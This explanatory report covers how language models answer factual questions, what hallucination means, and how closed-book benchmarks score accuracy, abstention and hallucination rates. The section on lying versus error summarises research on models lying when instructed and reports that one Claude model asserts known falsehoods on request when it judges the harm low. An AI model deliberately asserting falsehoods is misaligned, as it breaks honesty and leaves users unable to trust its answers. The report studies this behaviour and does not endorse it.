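# Language models as sources of factual knowledge: accuracy, hallucination and the training cutoff

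## What happens when a language model is asked for a fact

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Most people reach these models through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They use them to write, to program and to look up facts, such as a date, a drug's side effects or the holder of an office. Without a table of facts to consult, the model answers from what it learned in training, from text supplied by a user or a search tool, or from both, and the reader often cannot tell which.

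The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write in essentially this form:

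p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The formula has no term for truth. It produces accurate answers because accurate training text makes accurate continuations probable. Where the training text contained little on a subject, the probability spreads over answers of the right kind. Petroni and colleagues give an example from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, BERT gave Rome and Florence the same probability, to the precision shown, with Naples just behind.

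These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token of a very large body of text. Applying such a predictor repeatedly already yields a crude chatbot, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Adam Kalai. Developers then use post-training to shape the model into an assistant and to discourage false answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, Claude Fable 5.1 was pretrained on public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models, then post-trained, and has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The cutoff is the date at which the training data end, although a model's knowledge of a particular subject may end sooner. After training,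 the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions.

New information can still reach the model through its context window, the limited stretch of text it can use to predict the next token. The window holds the question, the earlier conversation, the developer's standing instructions and any documents provided.

### One question, three routes

If somebody asks in December 2026 where the most recent Summer Olympics took place, the answer is Paris, in 2024. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, includes several examples about the latest Games that show much of what can go wrong.

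If the assistant has no search tool, or does not use it, the context window contains little besides the question, so the answer has to come from parametric memory, the factual information held in the weights. This works only if the fact appeared in the training text, training stored it in the weights, and the wording of the question retrieves it. Bang and colleagues imagine asking a model with a cutoff of September 2023 about the most recent Summer Olympics. It answers Tokyo, 2021, which was correct when its data ended. In another of their examples, the model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Summer Olympics.

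The Cape Town example is contrived, because the Olympics are very well documented. Models fail this way more easily when asked about obscure facts. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

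With search, the model first generates a query. Software sends the query to a search engine and places passages from the results in the context window. The model then generates its answer as before, but the passages change the probabilities. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Given a page about the Paris Games, even a model whose training data stopped in 2023 will usually answer correctly. But the assistant may not search at all, the search may return an article from 2022 that calls Tokyo the latest Games, or the page may be wrong. The model can also answer incorrectly when the page is right. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which a user asks for the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved page explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital, but the model replies that the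 capital is Freedstadt.

The user may instead supply the text, such as a contract or an article to summarise. The user then generally wants to know what is in the document, whether or not it is true. Bang and colleagues use a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and ask where they took place according to the document. The correct answer is "Mars", even though the Games were really in Paris. If the model answers "Paris", its memory has overridden the text. Most errors with supplied text are more ordinary. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a company's revenue is below analysts' expectations in the article but above them in the model's summary.

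Developers also use supplied text to add facts missing from a model's weights. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in part, include a notice about the suspension of the company's Fable and Mythos models under US export controls. The events came after the model's training cutoff, so without the notice the model might deny that they had happened.

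A text helps a language model much more when it is in the prompt than when the model has only trained on it. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested this with nanochat, a family of small open models. Every version answered far more accurately when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from the model's own pretraining data. The relative gain shrank as the models grew, so it is probably smaller in the largest models.

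### What counts as a hallucination

The false birthdays are hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements that language models generate. This report uses the word only when the model also presents the statement as fact, so "I'm not sure, but perhaps 15 June" is a wrong guess rather than a hallucination.

Researchers also use "hallucination" in several other ways. Liu and colleagues trace the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As models became more capable and began to answer without any source, it came to mean false statements about the world. The older senses are still in use. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*,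 audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one agreed that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

The definitions differ most clearly on the Tokyo answer. Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input. The Tokyo answer is not a hallucination by this definition, because the training data supported it and the world changed afterward. Liu and colleagues ask whoever runs a test to specify a reference world and count claims that are false in it as hallucinations, so the Tokyo answer is one if the reference is today's world.

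Bang and colleagues prefer to judge answers against the training data because the truth about the world can be hard to define and even controversial. This is reasonable, but outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, and some HalluLens tests rely on the assumption that it includes Wikipedia. This report therefore judges answers by whether they are true, but it labels stale answers, which were once true and have since become false, separately because they call for a different remedy. The model that answered Tokyo needed newer information, while the one that answered Cape Town should have declined to answer. A test that grades answers only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish between these errors.

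An answer can also be unfaithful, meaning it disagrees with the sources the model was given. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001, but the model gives the correct year, 1998. Many authors call this an intrinsic hallucination and reserve "extrinsic" for errors that do not contradict the input. Below, "hallucination" refers only to false answers, so the Google answer is unfaithful but not a hallucination. The summary that turned a revenue miss into a success is both unfaithful and a hallucination.

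The same sentence can be a lie or a hallucination. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Because it is disputed whether models believe anything, the benchmark treats the answer a model gives when not pressured to deceive as its belief, provided that answer stays consistent across repeated and related questions. If the model then contradicts that answer under pressure, for example while drafting a press statement, the benchmark counts this as a lie. A model that sincerely gives a wrong answer is inaccurate but honest by this test.

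Some evidence suggests that the difference between lying and error is more than a matter of labels. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to lie in reply to questions that it otherwise almost always got right. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, its rate of false answers fell to about what it was without the instruction to lie. Lying on request in a small model is a rather special case, though. Developers also measure lying separately from ignorance in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low.

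A model that lacks a fact can avoid all this by abstaining, that is, by declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Abstention means that there are three outcomes to count instead of two. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

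Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and o4-mini scores slightly higher on it than gpt-5-thinking-mini. Horokh and Rizzo describe a net score that Anthropic used in 2026, with one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. On this measure, o4-mini scores −51 percentage points and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

A model needs some measure of its own reliability to abstain at the right moments. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, stated or computed, and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. A model can be well calibrated and still get most questions wrong, as long as its confidence is low.

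### Why a model is not a database

Knowledge in a model's weights is sometimes called crystallised. It stops changing when training ends, and it has no separate entries that an editor could correct.

A knowledge base stores facts as records such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). An editor can find the record and change it, and every later query returns the new value. If the record is missing, the query returns nothing. A language model instead spreads the information over weights that it also uses for many other predictions, and it answers a question about Dante with a probable continuation whether or not it learned the fact. To change the answer, developers have to train the model further or put the new fact in its context window.

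The wording of the question also matters. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised accuracy on a standard test of factual recall from 31.1% to 39.6% just by finding better prompts. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the fact is absent from the model. Databases are also sensitive to wording. Petroni and colleagues note that a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing if the database calls the relation "works-for".

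Petroni and colleagues proposed in 2019 that language models might become an alternative to knowledge bases. Nobody would need to design a schema or label data by hand, and users could ask about any relation. To test existing models, they turned facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked whether the model's top-ranked word was correct. On some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, the larger version of BERT scored 32.3%. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to contain them, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 1.4% on dates of birth in another collection. The test was narrow, since every answer had to be a single token from a list of about 21,000.

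In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They trained T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion weights, to answer without any text to consult. They called this closed-book question answering, after exams in which students may not bring notes. Larger versions did better, and the largest was competitive with systems that looked the answers up.

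Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that their model, T5, gave no indication of where an answer came from and produced realistic-looking answers when it was uncertain. Training could not guarantee that it would learn a given fact, and the researchers could not explicitly update or remove a fact afterwards. When they checked 150 supposed errors by hand, they found 17 questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article they referred to. For example, T5 named James Brokenshire as the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, while the answer key had Karen Bradley, who succeeded him in 2018.

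The older approach of looking facts up soon returned in a new form. Liu and colleagues cite work on retrieval-augmented generation from 2020 and on web search as a tool for language models from 2021. Current assistants combine these approaches. Claude Opus 5's instructions include the notice about export controls, and they also tell the model to look for newer information when it can search and otherwise to send the user to Anthropic's website.

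## How often models are right when they answer from memory

In December 2026, the best model answered 79% of questions correctly from memory and about 12% wrongly on AA-Omniscience, a hard test of specialist facts from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis. When the first version of the test appeared in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, and one of the two models that reached it, OpenAI's GPT-5, answered about half of the questions wrongly. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so these results don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

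### How a closed-book test works

The original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the bad ones. For example, it narrowed a question about "remoteness of damage" in contract law to a 2020 Privy Council case, because many cases have addressed that subject. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one document and not on knowledge of Python.

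Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The model is instructed to reply with only the answer, or to say that it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

Another model then compares the reply with the answer key and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The key is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that expresses only uncertainty counts as not attempted. Hedged guesses also count as not attempted, whether they are right or wrong. In an example from the grader's instructions, a model replies that it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply gets no credit, although Ginet is correct.

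The comparison above between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini comes from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which works in a similar way, except that people wrote its questions. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions, after removing duplicates and checking the answer keys. Anyone can download both sets, so a newer model may have been trained on the questions and answers. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason.

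### Three scores from one set of answers

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, and N their total. Jackson and colleagues use accuracy and the net score, both introduced above, and add a hallucination rate:

accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

Unlike the other two, the hallucination rate is calculated only from the questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

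In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The model ran at maximum effort, the setting at which it thinks the most before answering. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so 79 − 67 = 12% of responses were wrong answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of responses that were not correct, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

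Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and it abstains or gives a partial answer on the other 9. The 57% figure is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it did not get right, not among all 100. Excluding abstentions and partial answers, about 87% of its answers are right.

The table applies the same arithmetic to some other models. The shares of wrong answers and some of the net scores are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

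| Model | Test version and date | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1, September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
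| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but gave wrong answers to more than twice as many questions. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, and that second number was larger for Claude 4.1 Opus because it knew less. The share of all questions answered wrongly is therefore a better measure of how often a model will mislead someone, but leaderboards seldom show it.

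A model that becomes more willing to answer can give more right answers and more wrong ones, as happened between the two middle Fable models. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release and found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's, but the share of wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so the net score did not change, even though accuracy alone would suggest an improvement.

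Google's FACTS suite, which has a closed-book part, reports accuracy both on all questions and on those a model attempts. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of all the questions and 64.3% of those it attempted, and declined to answer 13%. About 31% of its responses were therefore wrong, which would be a hallucination rate of about 70% by Artificial Analysis' definition. These percentages all describe the same answers, so an "accuracy" or "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

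### Two ways to get a low hallucination rate

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the December leaderboard, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. It has only 1.7 billion weights, whereas Elon Musk says xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion.

On the original version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model this small can score so well because the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose a small model answers 5 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 8 wrong, and admits ignorance or gives a partial answer on the other 87. Its hallucination rate is 8/95, or about 8%, but its net score is −3.

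Gemini 4 Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index of overall capability, partly because it hallucinated less (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A model this capable probably doesn't avoid errors simply by knowing very little.

Argon is still well behind Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of at most 64 means an accuracy of at most about 66%, which is at least 13 points below Fable 5.2. The two Gemini models also give very few wrong answers. A 4% hallucination rate means wrong answers to about 1.4% of all questions if accuracy is 66%, and 2% if it is 50%.

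Whether Fable's extra correct answers outweigh its extra errors depends on how much harm an error does. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point for an error, which would lower the threshold to one in three. For a question about a drug dose, most people would want a much higher threshold. If each error subtracted three points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, while a model with 50% accuracy and 2% wrong answers would score 44 despite giving far fewer correct answers.

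Artificial Analysis' overall index gives more weight to knowledge than to caution. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Many other tests give no credit for abstaining, which may encourage developers to train models that guess.

### The trend since November 2025

In the first results Jackson and colleagues published, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that never answered would have ranked fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

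The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record net score to 13. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above that of Grok 4, which had shared the lead at 39%. These figures imply that roughly 40% of Gemini's responses were wrong, compared with 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Gemini led because it answered more questions correctly, but it still gave wrong answers to most of the remaining questions instead of declining to answer.

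By June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview held the record with a score of 33. Claude Fable 5 then scored 40, mainly because it was more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The last leaders on the original questions were GPT-6 Astra at high effort, with 44, and Fable 5.1, with 43, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

GPT-6 Astra improved mostly by guessing less. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a hallucination rate of 92%, so it almost never said it didn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra cut the rate to 51% at maximum effort and raised accuracy by 4 points. A developer can therefore reduce guessing without lowering overall accuracy, although Astra may still have declined some questions it would have got right.

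Net scores clearly rose over the year, but new models were not always more cautious than the ones before them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the test, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that too many models could answer, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new version, so an easier test does not explain why the record rose from 44 to 67. But the company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so the size of the rise is much less certain than its direction.

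Small differences between models deserve little weight. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June, but the accuracy and hallucination rate it published in September imply a score of 43. Chance seems unlikely to explain the change, because Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found almost no variation. Artificial Analysis may have changed how it ran or graded the test.

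The Fable scores also partly reflect answers from other models. Anthropic's system passes requests that it flags as risky to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly on scientific questions from tests that included AA-Omniscience. The score therefore reflects what a customer would get, and may be lower than Fable would score on its own.

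### Differences by size, effort, subject and language

Among models whose developers publish the weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with the number of weights, but the hallucination rate did not fall in the same way. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less. A model's size seems to determine how many facts it can recall, while how readily it declines to answer seems to depend more on how the developer trained it.

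General ability does not reliably predict a model's net score either. In the 2025 results, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' overall index but had poor net scores because they guessed so often. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 at high effort but had a better net score. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit systems with a search tool, since it can search for answers it cannot give from memory.

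More thinking helps a little, but not always. Fable 5.2 was 77% accurate at high effort and 79% at maximum. GPT-6 Astra had a slightly better net score at high effort than at the next higher setting. Extra thinking cannot supply a fact missing from the weights, although it may help a model recall one that is there or recognise a bad guess.

The best model also depends on the subject. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. All these models have since been replaced, so the rankings are of little use now, but they show that an overall score can hide large differences between subjects. A company that wants a model for tax questions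 would do better to test several on tax questions than to rely on their overall scores.

AA-Omniscience provides little evidence about accuracy in languages other than English, because all of its original questions are in English. Many of its sources also come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. Artificial Analysis tests other languages, from Hindi to Yoruba, with a multiple-choice test of about 400 questions per language. A model can get about a quarter of these right by guessing among the four options, and the score does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. A model with 79% accuracy on AA-Omniscience may not do as well in Yoruba, or on questions about Nigerian law in English.

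### How far to trust the scores

The questions are deliberately hard. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested them on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was difficult enough. OpenAI likewise looked for questions for SimpleQA that GPT-4, an older model, got wrong. Such tests are good at separating strong models from one another, but they overstate how often a model errs on ordinary questions. For example, a model that gets the heating value of coal coke wrong, which few people ask about, will still almost certainly know the capital of France.

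Choosing questions that current models fail may also exaggerate later progress. Models get some questions wrong partly by chance, for instance because the wording happens to be awkward for them. A later model may not fail the same questions, so it may score higher even if it knows no more. This effect is probably small compared with the rise in accuracy from 39% to 67% on the original questions, but it is a reason to treat the trend as approximate.

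When testing models, Artificial Analysis tells each one that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Most users don't give this instruction, and without it a model may guess more often. On the other hand, many assistants can search the web, which these tests do not allow.

Grading is another source of error. For the original test, Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. The grading instructions are somewhat inconsistent. They require a number to match the key to the last significant figure, yet one example accepts 1.75 where the key is 1.73 metres. Another example marks "100.2 million" correct where the key is 100 million, but "28.1 million" only partially correct where the key is 28. The boundary between correct and partially correct probably makes little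 difference to overall scores, since Fable 5.1's results imply that only about 2% of its responses were partially correct.

Faulty answer keys are likely to matter more as models improve. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that some of the original questions contained errors, and Roberts and colleagues found similar problems in a much older test when they checked by hand the answers from T5 that had been marked wrong. If 3 in every 100 keys were wrong (a hypothetical figure), they could account for a quarter of Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, but only about 6% of GPT-5's 49.

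Jackson and colleagues also worry that the structure and wording of questions written by GPT-5 could favour OpenAI's models. Any advantage can't have been very large, since GPT-5 had a net score of about −10. Leaked questions seem to be a smaller concern. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on its public questions as on its private ones. But the public questions were new then, so this mainly shows that they are a fair sample of the test. The gap may widen as later models train on the public questions.

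### People and long answers

Jackson and colleagues tested only models, so the nearest comparison with people comes from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. On its hardest 198 questions, experts with doctorates got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even with access to the web. GPQA is multiple choice and depends more on reasoning than AA-Omniscience does, so the percentages on the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, the GPQA results suggest that specialists' knowledge does not extend far beyond their own field. Probably nobody could answer 79% of questions on 42 professional topics from memory. A fairer test would compare a model with, say, a tax lawyer on questions about tax law, and let both decline to answer.

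Accuracy on short questions is also a poor guide to accuracy in long answers. A biography or an explanation of a disease contains dozens of claims. If each claim had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 50 claims would be free of errors only about 36% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since confusing the subject with someone else can make a whole biography wrong. In a long answer, a model can also leave out a date it cannot recall, whereas a test question may be about that very date. Its error rate per claim could therefore be much lower in a long answer than on AA-Omniscience, while the answer still contains a mistake.

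Researchers measure the accuracy of long answers by splitting them into single claims and checking each one. Min and colleagues did this in 2023 with FActScore, the share of claims that a reference source supports. A model can score well on this measure by writing only a few safe sentences. In 2024, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions on many topics and had a language model check the claims by searching the web. Their score also counts how many correct facts an answer provides, up to the number a reader might want. That number is a matter of judgment, and the checking model can make mistakes.

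None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index measures the factual accuracy of long answers from memory. The company also runs HealthBench, in which a model replies to 5,000 health conversations and another model grades the replies against criteria written by physicians. The score is adjusted for length because longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria. But the criteria also cover matters such as when to refer somebody to emergency care, so a HealthBench score is not the share of a model's medical claims that are true.

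## How facts are stored in a model's weights and recalled

A model can get a closed-book question wrong because training never stored the fact in its weights, or because the fact is stored but the question fails to elicit it. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these two problems, which need different remedies. More training data can supply a missing fact, but may do little for a model that already has it. For facts from Wikipedia, at least, the best models of early 2026 had stored nearly everything researchers asked about, and most of their errors were failures of recall.

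### How training writes a fact into the weights

Pretraining adjusts the weights slightly, many times over, to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. Training on the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" makes "Boardwalk" a little more probable after the words that precede it. One sentence usually changes very little, and later training on other text can undo the change, so most facts must appear repeatedly in the training text for the model to retain them.

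In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from several quiz collections and counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the documents caused the difference. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time, some with 176 billion weights, would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

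That estimate now looks too pessimistic. Grok 4, at a reported 3 trillion weights, is only about 17 times as large as a 176-billion-weight model, and newer models answer most of the specialist questions on AA-Omniscience. But outsiders can't count how often those facts appear in the training data, so this doesn't test the estimate directly. The rarest facts appear exactly once, and their share of the data, called the singleton rate, matters for the theory of hallucination in the next section.

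Repeating the same sentence is not enough to teach a model a fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorising the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing the fact, which means being able to use it in other contexts. The paper cites earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which models needed to see a fact in varied wordings to know it in this sense. A likely reason is that a fixed sentence lets the model link the answer to the exact wording. When the wording varies between documents, the subject's name is the only reliable clue to the answer.

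Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies to follow the process closely. Each fictional person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and a program used templates to turn these into sentences. The researchers held back some templates for each person and tested the model on those, so it could do well only by linking the person to the attribute, whatever the wording.

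The models learned in three phases. They first learned overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was, but nothing about individuals. Their performance then plateaued for a period almost proportional to the number of people in the data. They began to link individuals to their attributes only after this plateau.

During the plateau in scores, the models were still changing internally. At several stages of training, Zucchet and colleagues recorded one model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. They then imposed these patterns on a new model as it trained. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. A model apparently has to learn to attend to the person's name before it can efficiently store facts about that person. Until then, the corrections from wrong predictions are spread over irrelevant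 words.

When some people appeared in the training text much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model learned about the rare people more slowly. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later worked better than either an even or an uneven mix throughout. Real training data are also very uneven, so the many documents about famous people may help a model learn how to recall facts in general, even though they take up space that could have gone to obscure people. This is a guess based on experiments with artificial text and models of about 44 million weights, and the researchers only speculate that natural text works the same way.

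When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on biographies of new people, it lost much of its stored knowledge about the earlier people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. This is one reason developers seldom use brief further training to update a model's facts. A later section covers this problem and attempts to edit facts directly.

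### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. If a person's birthplace is equally likely to be any of 200 cities, it takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, to specify it. The biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which Zucchet and colleagues adapted, have 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birthplaces, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers. The employer determines the city of work, so that adds nothing. One biography, leaving aside the name, therefore contains

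log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 16.04 + 7.64 + 8.23 + 6.64 + 8.04 ≈ 47 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million such biographies. They used how well each model predicted the attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight (parameter), almost regardless of their size and design. With 100 exposures per fact, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

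For a model with 8 billion weights, the higher figure gives

2 × 8 billion = 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

That is enough to store the attributes of about 340 million of these fictional people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion weights, which can store 14 billion bits, has room for more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Real models of this size fall far short of that. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reasoning* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. One explanation is that few facts appear in 1,000 useful contexts. Another is that most web text contains little worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and showed the model each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. At that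 rate, 8 billion weights would hold about 400 million bits instead of 8 billion. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

The total amount of knowledge in the world is also hard to estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, even after 100 passes through them. This seems to conflict with the idea that 7 billion weights are enough for Wikipedia and the textbooks. The 2-bit figure is well supported for artificial biographies, but any claim about how much of the world's knowledge fits into a model depends on a much rougher estimate of how much there is.

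Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, by measuring something else. They count information as memorised if access to the model makes the training data easier to compress:

memorised bits = bits needed to describe the data − bits needed when the model is available

To rule out any contribution from general patterns, the researchers trained small models on random strings of tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the models' capacity.

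A random string has no grammar or meaning, so the model can learn only the string itself. Every improvement in prediction counts towards the 3.6 bits, even if the model could never use it to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts about people, and their models also had to learn to read the sentences and connect each attribute to a name. The 3.6 figure is therefore closer to raw storage, and their figure of 2 is closer to usable knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* overlooks this difference when it presents 3.6 as a refinement of 2. The result also depends heavily on the set-up. With a method based on that of Morris and colleagues, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained only about 0.8 bits per weight for models that memorised random labels.

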